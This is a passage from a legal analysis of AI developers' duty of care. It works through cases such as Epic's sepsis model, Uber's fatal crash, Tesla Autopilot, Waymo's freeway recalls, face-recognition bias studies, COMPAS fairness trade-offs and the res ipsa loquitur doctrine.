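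D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical model designed for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten versions, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers had only 287 images from that type of camera, but the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

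Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. In one earlier study, a skin-cancer classifier had come to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it on the same images will not help, because the ink does predict cancer in them, so the developer needs images without ink. When the training process is underspecified, a developer can train several versions of the model, stress-test each on deliberately difficult or altered inputs, and keep the best.

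Developers often argue that making a model more robust would make it less accurate, which would add to the burden in Hand's inequality. They are sometimes right. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes that classifiers trained to ignore patterns invisible to people lose some accuracy. But choosing the most robust of several equally accurate models requires only extra training and testing, which is inexpensive for a tumour detector. It would be unreasonable to expect a developer to train a frontier language model fifty times, but the developer could repeat the last and least expensive stage of training.

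### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the safety standard for driving functions published in 2022, covers dangers that can arise even when every sensor and computer works as designed, such as when a car misreads a situation its designers did not prepare it for. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A developer should test the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, and should search for unknown ones so that it can do the same for them. Because it can never prove that it has found them all, it has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk.

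Carmakers also define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which a system is meant to work. Together, these ideas suggest a fairly clear duty of care. Developers should test the conditions they can list, search for the ones they can't, and limit use to the conditions they have validated. A court does not have to adopt a private standard written for vehicles, but the duty also makes sense for the hospital agent. Its developer could list conditions to test, such as a new hospital, a holiday weekend, a flu epidemic and a failure of the records system. It could also simulate unusual days to find other problems, and make the agent pass its decisions to a nurse when a day looks unlike any in the tests.

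Random simulation is a poor way to search for rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million trips, a million random trips have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues chose disturbances that were likely to make a system fail, and found failures that random testing would almost never have encountered. So a developer that has simulated a million trips may still have to explain how it chose them.

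The line between the two groups of scenarios also depends on how hard the developer has thought. No engineer would list Bruce Springsteen's face on a bus as a hazard, but one who trains a taxi to brake for faces could easily list pictures of faces. A court should ask what a competent team would have listed rather than accept the developer's own list of known hazards, because otherwise the firm that thought of the fewest hazards would have the best defence.

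### A sepsis model in another hospital

Epic Systems sells many American hospitals their records software and has also sold them a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre.

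Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With a typical alert setting, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospital stays. About one in eight of these alerts was correct, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

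A move to a new hospital is among the easiest changes to foresee, and testing for it required only old records. Epic could have asked a few customers to run the test before selling the model widely. The hospitals could also have run it, as Michigan's researchers did, so a jury might divide the blame between them and Epic. Epic disputed the study. According to the health news site STAT, the company revised the model in 2022, adopted a more common definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The new definition suggests that differences between patients were only part of the problem, and that Epic and Michigan partly disagreed about what counted as sepsis.

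An individual patient would struggle to prove causation, as with the skin-cancer app, because doctors often recognise sepsis without software. The model flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

### A pedestrian outside a crossing

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB. That left enough time to stop. But because she was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the software kept reclassifying her, first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

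The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians away from crossings. About three-quarters of the pedestrians killed on American roads die away from intersections, and about three-quarters die in the dark. A team that looked up these statistics would have put this scenario near the top of its list of scenarios to handle.

Uber could answer that the car was a prototype and that its human operator was there to handle what the software could not. That is a reasonable way to limit the use of an unproven system if the operator is watching, but Uber rarely checked whether its operators were. No court decided whether the company was negligent. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

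### Autopilot away from the motorway

*Benavides v. Tesla* is mainly about limiting use. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

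Tesla's manual said the steering feature was meant for controlled-access motorways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. After the 2016 crash that killed Joshua Brown, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. That made it hard for Tesla to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Its better argument was about causation, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking.

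Before trial, the judge dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, so the jury decided claims of design defect and failure to warn, not negligence. In August 2025 it found for the plaintiffs and assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the responsibility. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict is therefore evidence of how jurors react to a system used outside its intended conditions, but not a ruling on what reasonable care requires.

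Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had ignored a cap in Florida law. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of such systems had died in committee in March.

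### Waymo and the roadworks

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and has had trouble with roadworks throughout 2026. It described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

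Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. It began resuming freeway operations on June 25, and every driverless car had the new version by June 29. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

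California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, saying the Burlingame incident had happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for the freeway problem (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

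Nobody was hurt in the incidents that California cited, so nobody has an injury to sue for. But if one of those cars hit a road worker, her lawyer would have little trouble showing that the harm was foreseeable. Roadworks are common, and by November Waymo had recorded 13 entries into roadworks and recalled its software because of them.

### Whether a good average is an answer

Waymo would have an impressive safety record to show the jury. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

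This would not answer the worker's claim. A surgeon who loses fewer patients than her colleagues is still liable if she carelessly leaves a sponge inside one of them. Suppose human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance in which Waymo's cars cause 180. Ten of the 180 happen in closed lanes and cost $500,000 each, and a $2 million improvement would prevent all ten. A reasonable company would make the improvement, because it would prevent $5 million in losses for $2 million. The 820 crashes that the cars already avoid don't affect this calculation, because the cars would avoid them with or without the improvement.

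The average also comes from somewhat different driving. Waymo did not begin offering passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. American courts sometimes let a company show that similar accidents have not happened before, but usually only if the earlier conditions were substantially similar. Three entries without an injury also do not show that entering a closure is safe. If each entry had a one-in-five chance of injuring someone, the chance of no injuries in all three would still be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

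The record would matter much more if the worker's lawyer argued that Waymo should not operate driverless cars at all. It would also matter if fixing one problem made another worse. For example, a car that brakes hard for every cone on a freeway may get hit from behind. Waymo's account of the May incidents suggests that its software was already balancing one hazard against another.

If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers holds on freeways, keeping its cars off them would lead to more injuries, because some passengers would ride with human drivers instead. That is a decent argument against a permanent ban, but a poor one against routing cars around planned closures, which a company can often learn about in advance.

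### Monitoring after release

A developer's duty of care continues after release. Monitoring reveals hazards the developer did not know about, and a developer that learns of a hazard has to decide whether to warn people, repair the system or restrict its use.

American law has traditionally been cautious about imposing duties on sellers after a sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement on products liability, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers later, if the danger is serious enough and the seller can find and reach them. It generally does not have to recall the product unless the government orders a recall or the seller begins one voluntarily. This makes sense for a toaster, because the manufacturer does not know where most of its toasters are and cannot alter them remotely. Waymo, by contrast, owns all of its cars and updated the whole fleet in two weeks.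 A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for everybody or switch it off the same day. A court that applied ordinary negligence to such a developer should expect more of it, because the precaution is so much less burdensome.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a company normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect results from something within its control, either an update or the lack of an update needed for safety.

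Monitoring also changes what a plaintiff can prove. The American rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence applies only to repairs made after the plaintiff's own injury. A worker hurt in November could therefore generally use Waymo's June software update to show that the company knew about construction zones and thought it could address them. She would then ask how Waymo had tested the update before sending cars back onto the freeway, and the company would need good test records to answer. The update's failure would not prove that Waymo was careless, since the cars may have entered construction zones in November for a different reason.

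Two other Waymo recalls show how monitoring adds to the list of known hazards. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. An engineer could have listed both scenarios in advance. A plaintiff would want to know whether Waymo did and what its tests had found.

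Developers can also learn from one another's failures. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). She thinks many of them resulted from a failure to consider what might happen, which places them between the deliberate and the truly unforeseeable. A firm that never looks at such reports will find it harder to say that nobody could have known. But Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists, so it favours incidents that attract attention.

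A developer that monitors a sepsis model by counting complaints would learn about false alarms but very little about the patients the model missed, because the model produces no alert when it misses someone. Finding those cases requires a different kind of monitoring. Wong and colleagues found them only by comparing the model's scores with what later happened to the patients.

A long period without trouble can also mislead a developer. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in early adaptive controllers, which adjust their settings to suit the machine they run. While the machine was steady, the controller received too little information to keep its settings accurate. The settings drifted unnoticed until the machine suddenly began to swing back and forth. Similarly, a good safety record can make people in an organisation complacent, so that they gradually stop following procedures.

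The heart patient's family's case would depend heavily on when the developer learned of the problem. If a nurse at another hospital had told the developer in March that the agent was moving heart patients down the list, a death in May would be much harder to defend than one in February, because the developer would have had two months to put a person back in charge of those decisions.

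## What developers know and can test about unrepresentative data

A developer whose data leaves people out can usually find the problem before release by measuring error rates separately for each group, whereas the hospital agent's developer might not learn of its problem until a nurse complains. Outsiders have run such tests on commercial products for more than a decade, so developers will rarely persuade a court that this kind of failure was unforeseeable. They have a better argument when nobody recorded who belonged to the group, or when no amount of care would close the gap between groups.

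### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a model reads X-rays for broken wrists. Adults make up 95 per cent of its cases, and it makes an error on 2 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent are children, whose growth plates can look like fractures and who hardly appear in the training data. It makes an error on 30 per cent of them. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 per cent.

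Children account for 1.5 of those 3.4 points, or about 44 per cent of all the errors. The average looks harmless, as the skin-cancer app's did, but an engineer who read through the errors would probably notice how many of the wrists were small.

A proper test requires little more, since a radiologist could check 100 children's wrist X-rays in a day. The developer should expect about 30 errors in those 100, compared with 2 if the model were as accurate on children as on adults. With equal accuracy, the chance of ten or more errors would be less than 1 in 20,000. If hospitals use the model on 100,000 patients a year, it makes about 1,400 more errors on children than it would at the adult rate. The developer could avoid most of these by restricting the model to adults, even without more children's X-rays to train on. In Hand's inequality, the burden of these precautions (B) is therefore tiny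 compared with the expected harm (P × L).

Small gaps are much harder to find. If the error rate for children were 3 per cent instead of 30, the developer would need roughly 1,700 children's X-rays for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A court should be slower to blame a developer for missing such a small gap.

### Gender Shades

Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of whom worked at the FBI, reported in 2012 that commercial face recognition was less accurate for Black people, women and young adults. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the problem famous six years later. It began with two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face-analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other, so software could do very well on either while failing many people with dark skin.

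They then built their own collection from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and labelled each by skin type. They used it to test three commercial products that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second round of tests, *Actionable Auditing*, on newer versions of the same products. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses:

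| Product | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

The last column would help a plaintiff most. All three companies reduced the error within about a year of the first tests, and two nearly eliminated it, so the technology evidently did not make the error unavoidable. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. Amazon's misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent. Either the two firms had not run a similar test on their own products, although the method was public, or they had run one and not yet fixed the errors it found.

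Amazon objected, with some justification, that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people widely cited results from sex-classification studies against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. Before the NIST study, a face-recognition developer could fairly have said that *Gender Shades* tested a different task, but it would still have had to explain why it ignored Klare's work.

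### NIST's study of face recognition

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US government files. They counted false positives, where the software matches images of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two images of the same person.

False-negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, but false-positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training faces strongly affects these rates.

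Many academic researchers had missed the larger gap, which was in false positives, because of how they measured errors. Face-recognition software gives each pair of pictures a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold, and nearly every system uses the same threshold for everybody. The researchers had often held the false-positive rate constant and compared only false negatives, so their results hid the difference in false positives. A developer could therefore have run a subgroup test in good faith and still have measured the wrong thing, though that excuse was much weaker after December 2019.

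The right test also needs relatively few photographs, because every pair of people is a separate trial. Photographs of 1,000 people from one group make 499,500 pairs. If the software wrongly matches pairs at the expected rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer will see about 50 false matches. If the rate for that group is a hundred times higher, the developer will see about 5,000.

Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A careful buyer could have chosen one of these. Grother and colleagues wrote that it was up to the owners of such systems to "know their algorithm", preferably by testing it on their own images.

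### Whether the gaps persist

Some facial recognition products, though not all, make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police used to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a wrong match. At one setting, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women.

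The police had known about the bias for over a year. According to documents that the Guardian reported that month, police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but withdrew the order after forces complained. The higher threshold had reduced the share of searches that produced a possible lead from 56 to 14 per cent. That loss counts toward B. But raising the threshold was not the only precaution available, since the Home Office had by then bought a newer algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

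Medical models still have similar gaps. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested a leading chest X-ray model on five datasets from around the world. They reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that the model matched specialists on average but missed disease in women and Black patients more often than radiologists did, and most often in Black women. A developer with the same datasets could have run the same comparison.

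### Bridges and the duty to check

The clearest ruling on a failure to check for possible discrimination comes from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. South Wales Police scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a watchlist, in what the court's *Press Summary* (2020) describes as a pilot project. Edward Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, challenged this in court. Under a statutory equality duty, British public authorities must give proper thought to whether their actions might discriminate. In August 2020 the court held that the police had breached this duty, both on the two days at issue in the case and on an ongoing basis, according to Law Gazette.

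According to *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a blog post by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the police were at fault for not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. Nobody had shown that it was. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data. The judges thought this might be understandable for commercial reasons, but it did not relieve the police of their duty, which Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, called "non-delegable" in a talk on the case.

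The police had some figures on the race and sex of people whom the software had wrongly matched, but they had no record of the crowd to compare them with. To protect privacy, the software deleted the face of anyone who did not trigger an alert. If 90 of 100 false alerts were for white people, that would be reassuring in a crowd that was 70 per cent white but worrying in one that was 98 per cent white.

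Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat Bridges's case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected by its algorithm should have to test it. The answer would help a negligence claimant less, because Bridges could win without showing that a check would have found anything, while someone suing for an injury would also have to show that the check would have revealed a problem and that fixing it would have prevented the injury.

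### Rite Aid and Robert Williams

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition recklessly in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software sent alerts about supposed shoplifters to staff, who followed, searched or accused customers who had done nothing, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that false alerts were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked false alerts afterwards. In one five-day period, the system reported the same person in more than 130 stores across the country, which anyone checking the alerts would have recognised as an error.

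Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC had relied on its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. This test is close to Hand's inequality, but a regulator applies it instead of a jury.

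Rite Aid was a deployer, and one of its suppliers had expressly refused to promise that the software was accurate. That refusal put Rite Aid on notice, but the FTC did not decide whether the supplier had been careful. A year later, the FTC acted against a developer, IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people rather than the millions it claimed. Because the case was about deception, a developer that had tested just as little but made no promises might have avoided it.

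The arrest of Robert Williams shows that a deployer can cause harm that subgroup testing would not have prevented. After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the security video through face-recognition software. The software's possible matches included an old driving-licence photograph of Williams, who is Black. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of six photographs. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

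Grother and colleagues explain that in investigations like this, software often returns a fixed number of candidates, no matter how weak the resemblance. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent. The software then produces, say, 50 wrong faces regardless of the group, so the difference in false positives between groups hardly matters, and the outcome depends on how people treat the list. Hoffmann observes more generally that testing can reduce an AI system's errors but not the limits of human oversight.

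Detroit's main lapse was to treat a lead as an identification. Its police chief said in June 2020 that relying on the software alone would fail to solve a case 95 to 97 per cent of the time, so the department apparently understood the tool's limits. The developer may also have been at fault, for example if it sold software that it knew ranked dark-skinned faces badly, or did not explain what the list meant. Williams sued the city and a detective, not the developer. His claims were under the Constitution and Michigan's civil rights law rather than for negligence. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on face recognition alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows it.

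### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

Negligence law mostly covers physical harm, so a similar duty for biased decisions about jobs or loans would have to come from a statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created one by requiring developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had a separate duty and had to review each system every year. The law presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it had produced the required documents, but the attorney general could rebut this presumption.

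The duty never bound anyone because Colorado never implemented the original act, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirms in *A view from DC*. According to CFO Dive, the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 companies in Colorado are under neither set of duties.

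The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the 2024 act and drops its duty of care, as EPIC notes with some regret in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Under the new bill, a developer mainly has to give deployers information, including the system's "known limitations", whereas the 2024 act also covered reasonably foreseeable ones. Narrowing the disclosure is a bad change, because a developer that never ran a subgroup test knows of fewer limitations and so has less to disclose.

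Fault still matters in one kind of case. If someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is responsible only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own wrongdoing. A court will presumably have to ask which of the two could have tested for the problem and had reason to. Suppose a developer sold a hiring tool without comparing its scores for men and women, and the employer ignored a year of shortlists skewed toward one sex. Both could have checked for the disparity, but the developer could have done so before any applicant lost out on a job.

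### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has published online as amended in July 2026, requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom it will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data.

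Whether data is representative therefore depends on where the developer intends to sell the product. Data from Swedish patients might be adequate for a product used only in Sweden but plainly inadequate for one sold in France. The article does not specify how many children's X-rays are enough or how large a difference in error is acceptable, so experts would have to argue about both, much as they would in a negligence case.

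Article 10 of the EU AI Act became law in 2024 but does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since July 27, moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems include many used for hiring and credit. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

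After those dates, a breach of Article 10 could help an injured person considerably. The revised Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaches certain safety requirements, and a rule about data biases that affect health looks like one of them. Until then, a claimant's lawyer can cite the article only as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

### Groups that nobody recorded

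A developer can't count errors by race if its records don't include race. Developers in Europe could also point out that data protection law restricts collecting this information. The original AI Act made an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines that exception, which the July amendments replaced with a broader one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, developers and deployers of other AI systems may now also use sensitive data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards.

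This weakens the excuse but does not remove it, because the broader exception expressly creates no obligation to test. Developers often do not need anyone's records for this. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled public photographs by eye, and Grother and colleagues used country of birth where they had no information on race.

It is harder to test for a group that nobody has thought of. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described a model for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that had an overall AUC of 0.87. But most of the patients with collapsed lungs in the data had already been treated, and their X-rays showed the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients and 0.77 for those without a tube, who still needed a diagnosis. The dataset didn't record the tubes, so the researchers had to look at the images and label them. An engineer might reasonably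 have missed this in 2017, but a radiologist who spent an hour reviewing the model's errors would probably have noticed it. A court might therefore ask whether the developer had shown the errors to a radiologist.

Testing combinations of groups is also difficult. With two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and ten medical conditions, there are 600 combinations. At 100 cases each, the developer would need 60,000 labelled cases, and for some combinations it might not find 100 people. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, testing all 600 combinations with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms.

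A reasonable developer doesn't test every combination of traits, but the British police figures show why it should test some. A developer that compared Black people with white people, and women with men, could still have missed how badly the software performed for Black women. It makes sense to start with combinations that earlier studies have found to be at risk, then add any for which doctors or customers can give a reason to expect problems. If a patient has a combination of traits that nobody had reason to single out, her injury is weak evidence of carelessness, even if the model does fail people like her.

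### COMPAS and incompatible measures of fairness

A developer may test every group and still be unable to remove a disparity between them. COMPAS, the risk score that judges used in *State v. Loomis*, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those not charged with a new crime over the next two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants.

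Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures were right, and researchers soon proved that a score can rarely be fair by both measures when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova's version of the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and PPV the share of flagged people who do reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

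FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender. Suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If half of one group reoffends, the tool wrongly flags 40 per cent of those who do not. If 30 per cent of the other group reoffends, it wrongly flags only 17 per cent. The developer could equalise the false-positive rates, for instance by using different thresholds, but the PPV or FNR would then differ between the groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that give each person a probability.

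A plaintiff therefore can't prove carelessness just by showing that two groups differ on one measure. The developer should be able to say which measure it chose and why, and that choice is usually easier in an injury case than in sentencing. The victim of a missed cancer cares about the false negative rate, and a developer that kept that rate low for every group could defend a difference in false alarms. ProPublica's critics and defenders had to use new criminal charges to measure reoffending, and those charges partly reflect whom the police watch, just as health-care costs partly reflect who gets care.

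The theorem also assumes a fixed level of accuracy, but a developer can often raise accuracy for the group its system serves worst. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-disease models on 656 images chosen to include many people with dark skin. The models did worse on dark skin than on light, but further training on images from the same collection closed the gap. The maker of the skin-cancer app would have trouble explaining why it had not tried something similar.

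## When the failure itself is evidence of negligence

Someone injured by an AI system often cannot show what the developer tested, because the developer has the records. An old legal rule for plaintiffs in this position, res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone was careless. The rule suits some AI failures much better than others.

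### The barrel of flour

On July 18, 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking down Scotland Road in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's upstairs storeroom and hit him on the shoulder. The injury left him permanently lame, according to *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007). Byrne's witnesses had seen the barrel hit him, but none knew why it had fallen. The trial judge therefore ruled that there was no evidence of negligence for a jury to consider.

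On appeal, the dealer's lawyer argued that the workmen might have taken the utmost care, and that "[s]urmise ought not to be substituted for strict proof". The judges ruled unanimously for Byrne. Chief Baron Pollock said that a barrel could not roll out of a warehouse without some negligence, and that it would be "preposterous" to make the victim call witnesses from the warehouse to prove it. Baron Bramwell pointed out that the dealer knew how the accident had happened and had chosen not to tell the jury.

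The court in *Byrne v. Boadle* treated the accident as evidence of negligence because it probably came from carelessness and because the defendant had the information about what happened. People injured by AI can nearly always rely on the second reason, but they will find it harder to show that the failure probably came from carelessness.

In most American states, a jury may infer negligence but does not have to. In a few, it must find for the plaintiff unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

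### The modern rule

The Second Restatement of Torts applied the rule to events that ordinarily do not occur in the absence of negligence. In *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur*, Kaye (1979) objected that this wording is inaccurate if taken literally, especially for rare accidents. In *Brannon v. Wood* (1968), a man went into hospital to have a tumour near his spine removed, and emergency measures to stop internal bleeding left him paralysed from the waist down. Such an injury hardly ever happens when surgeons are careful, but it may also be rare when they are careless. The Oregon Supreme Court refused to infer negligence because nobody had shown that negligence was the more likely cause when such an injury did happen.

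The Third Restatement has better wording. Its section 17, quoted in full in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Twerski, 2009), lets a jury infer negligence if that type of accident usually results from carelessness by a certain class of people or firms, and the defendant is the relevant member of that class. This replaces an older requirement that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. If the axle of a new car snaps, the driver was in control of the car, but the carmaker is more likely to be at fault. Twerski, a harsh critic of the old requirement, welcomes the change.

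The older requirement still applies in some places. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 417. Special Doctrines* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, requires the plaintiff to prove that only the defendant controlled the cause of the harm. The heart patient's family would struggle to prove this, since the hospital and the developer both had some control over the scheduling agent. Under the Third Restatement, they could instead try to show that deaths like his usually result from carelessness by developers rather than by hospitals.

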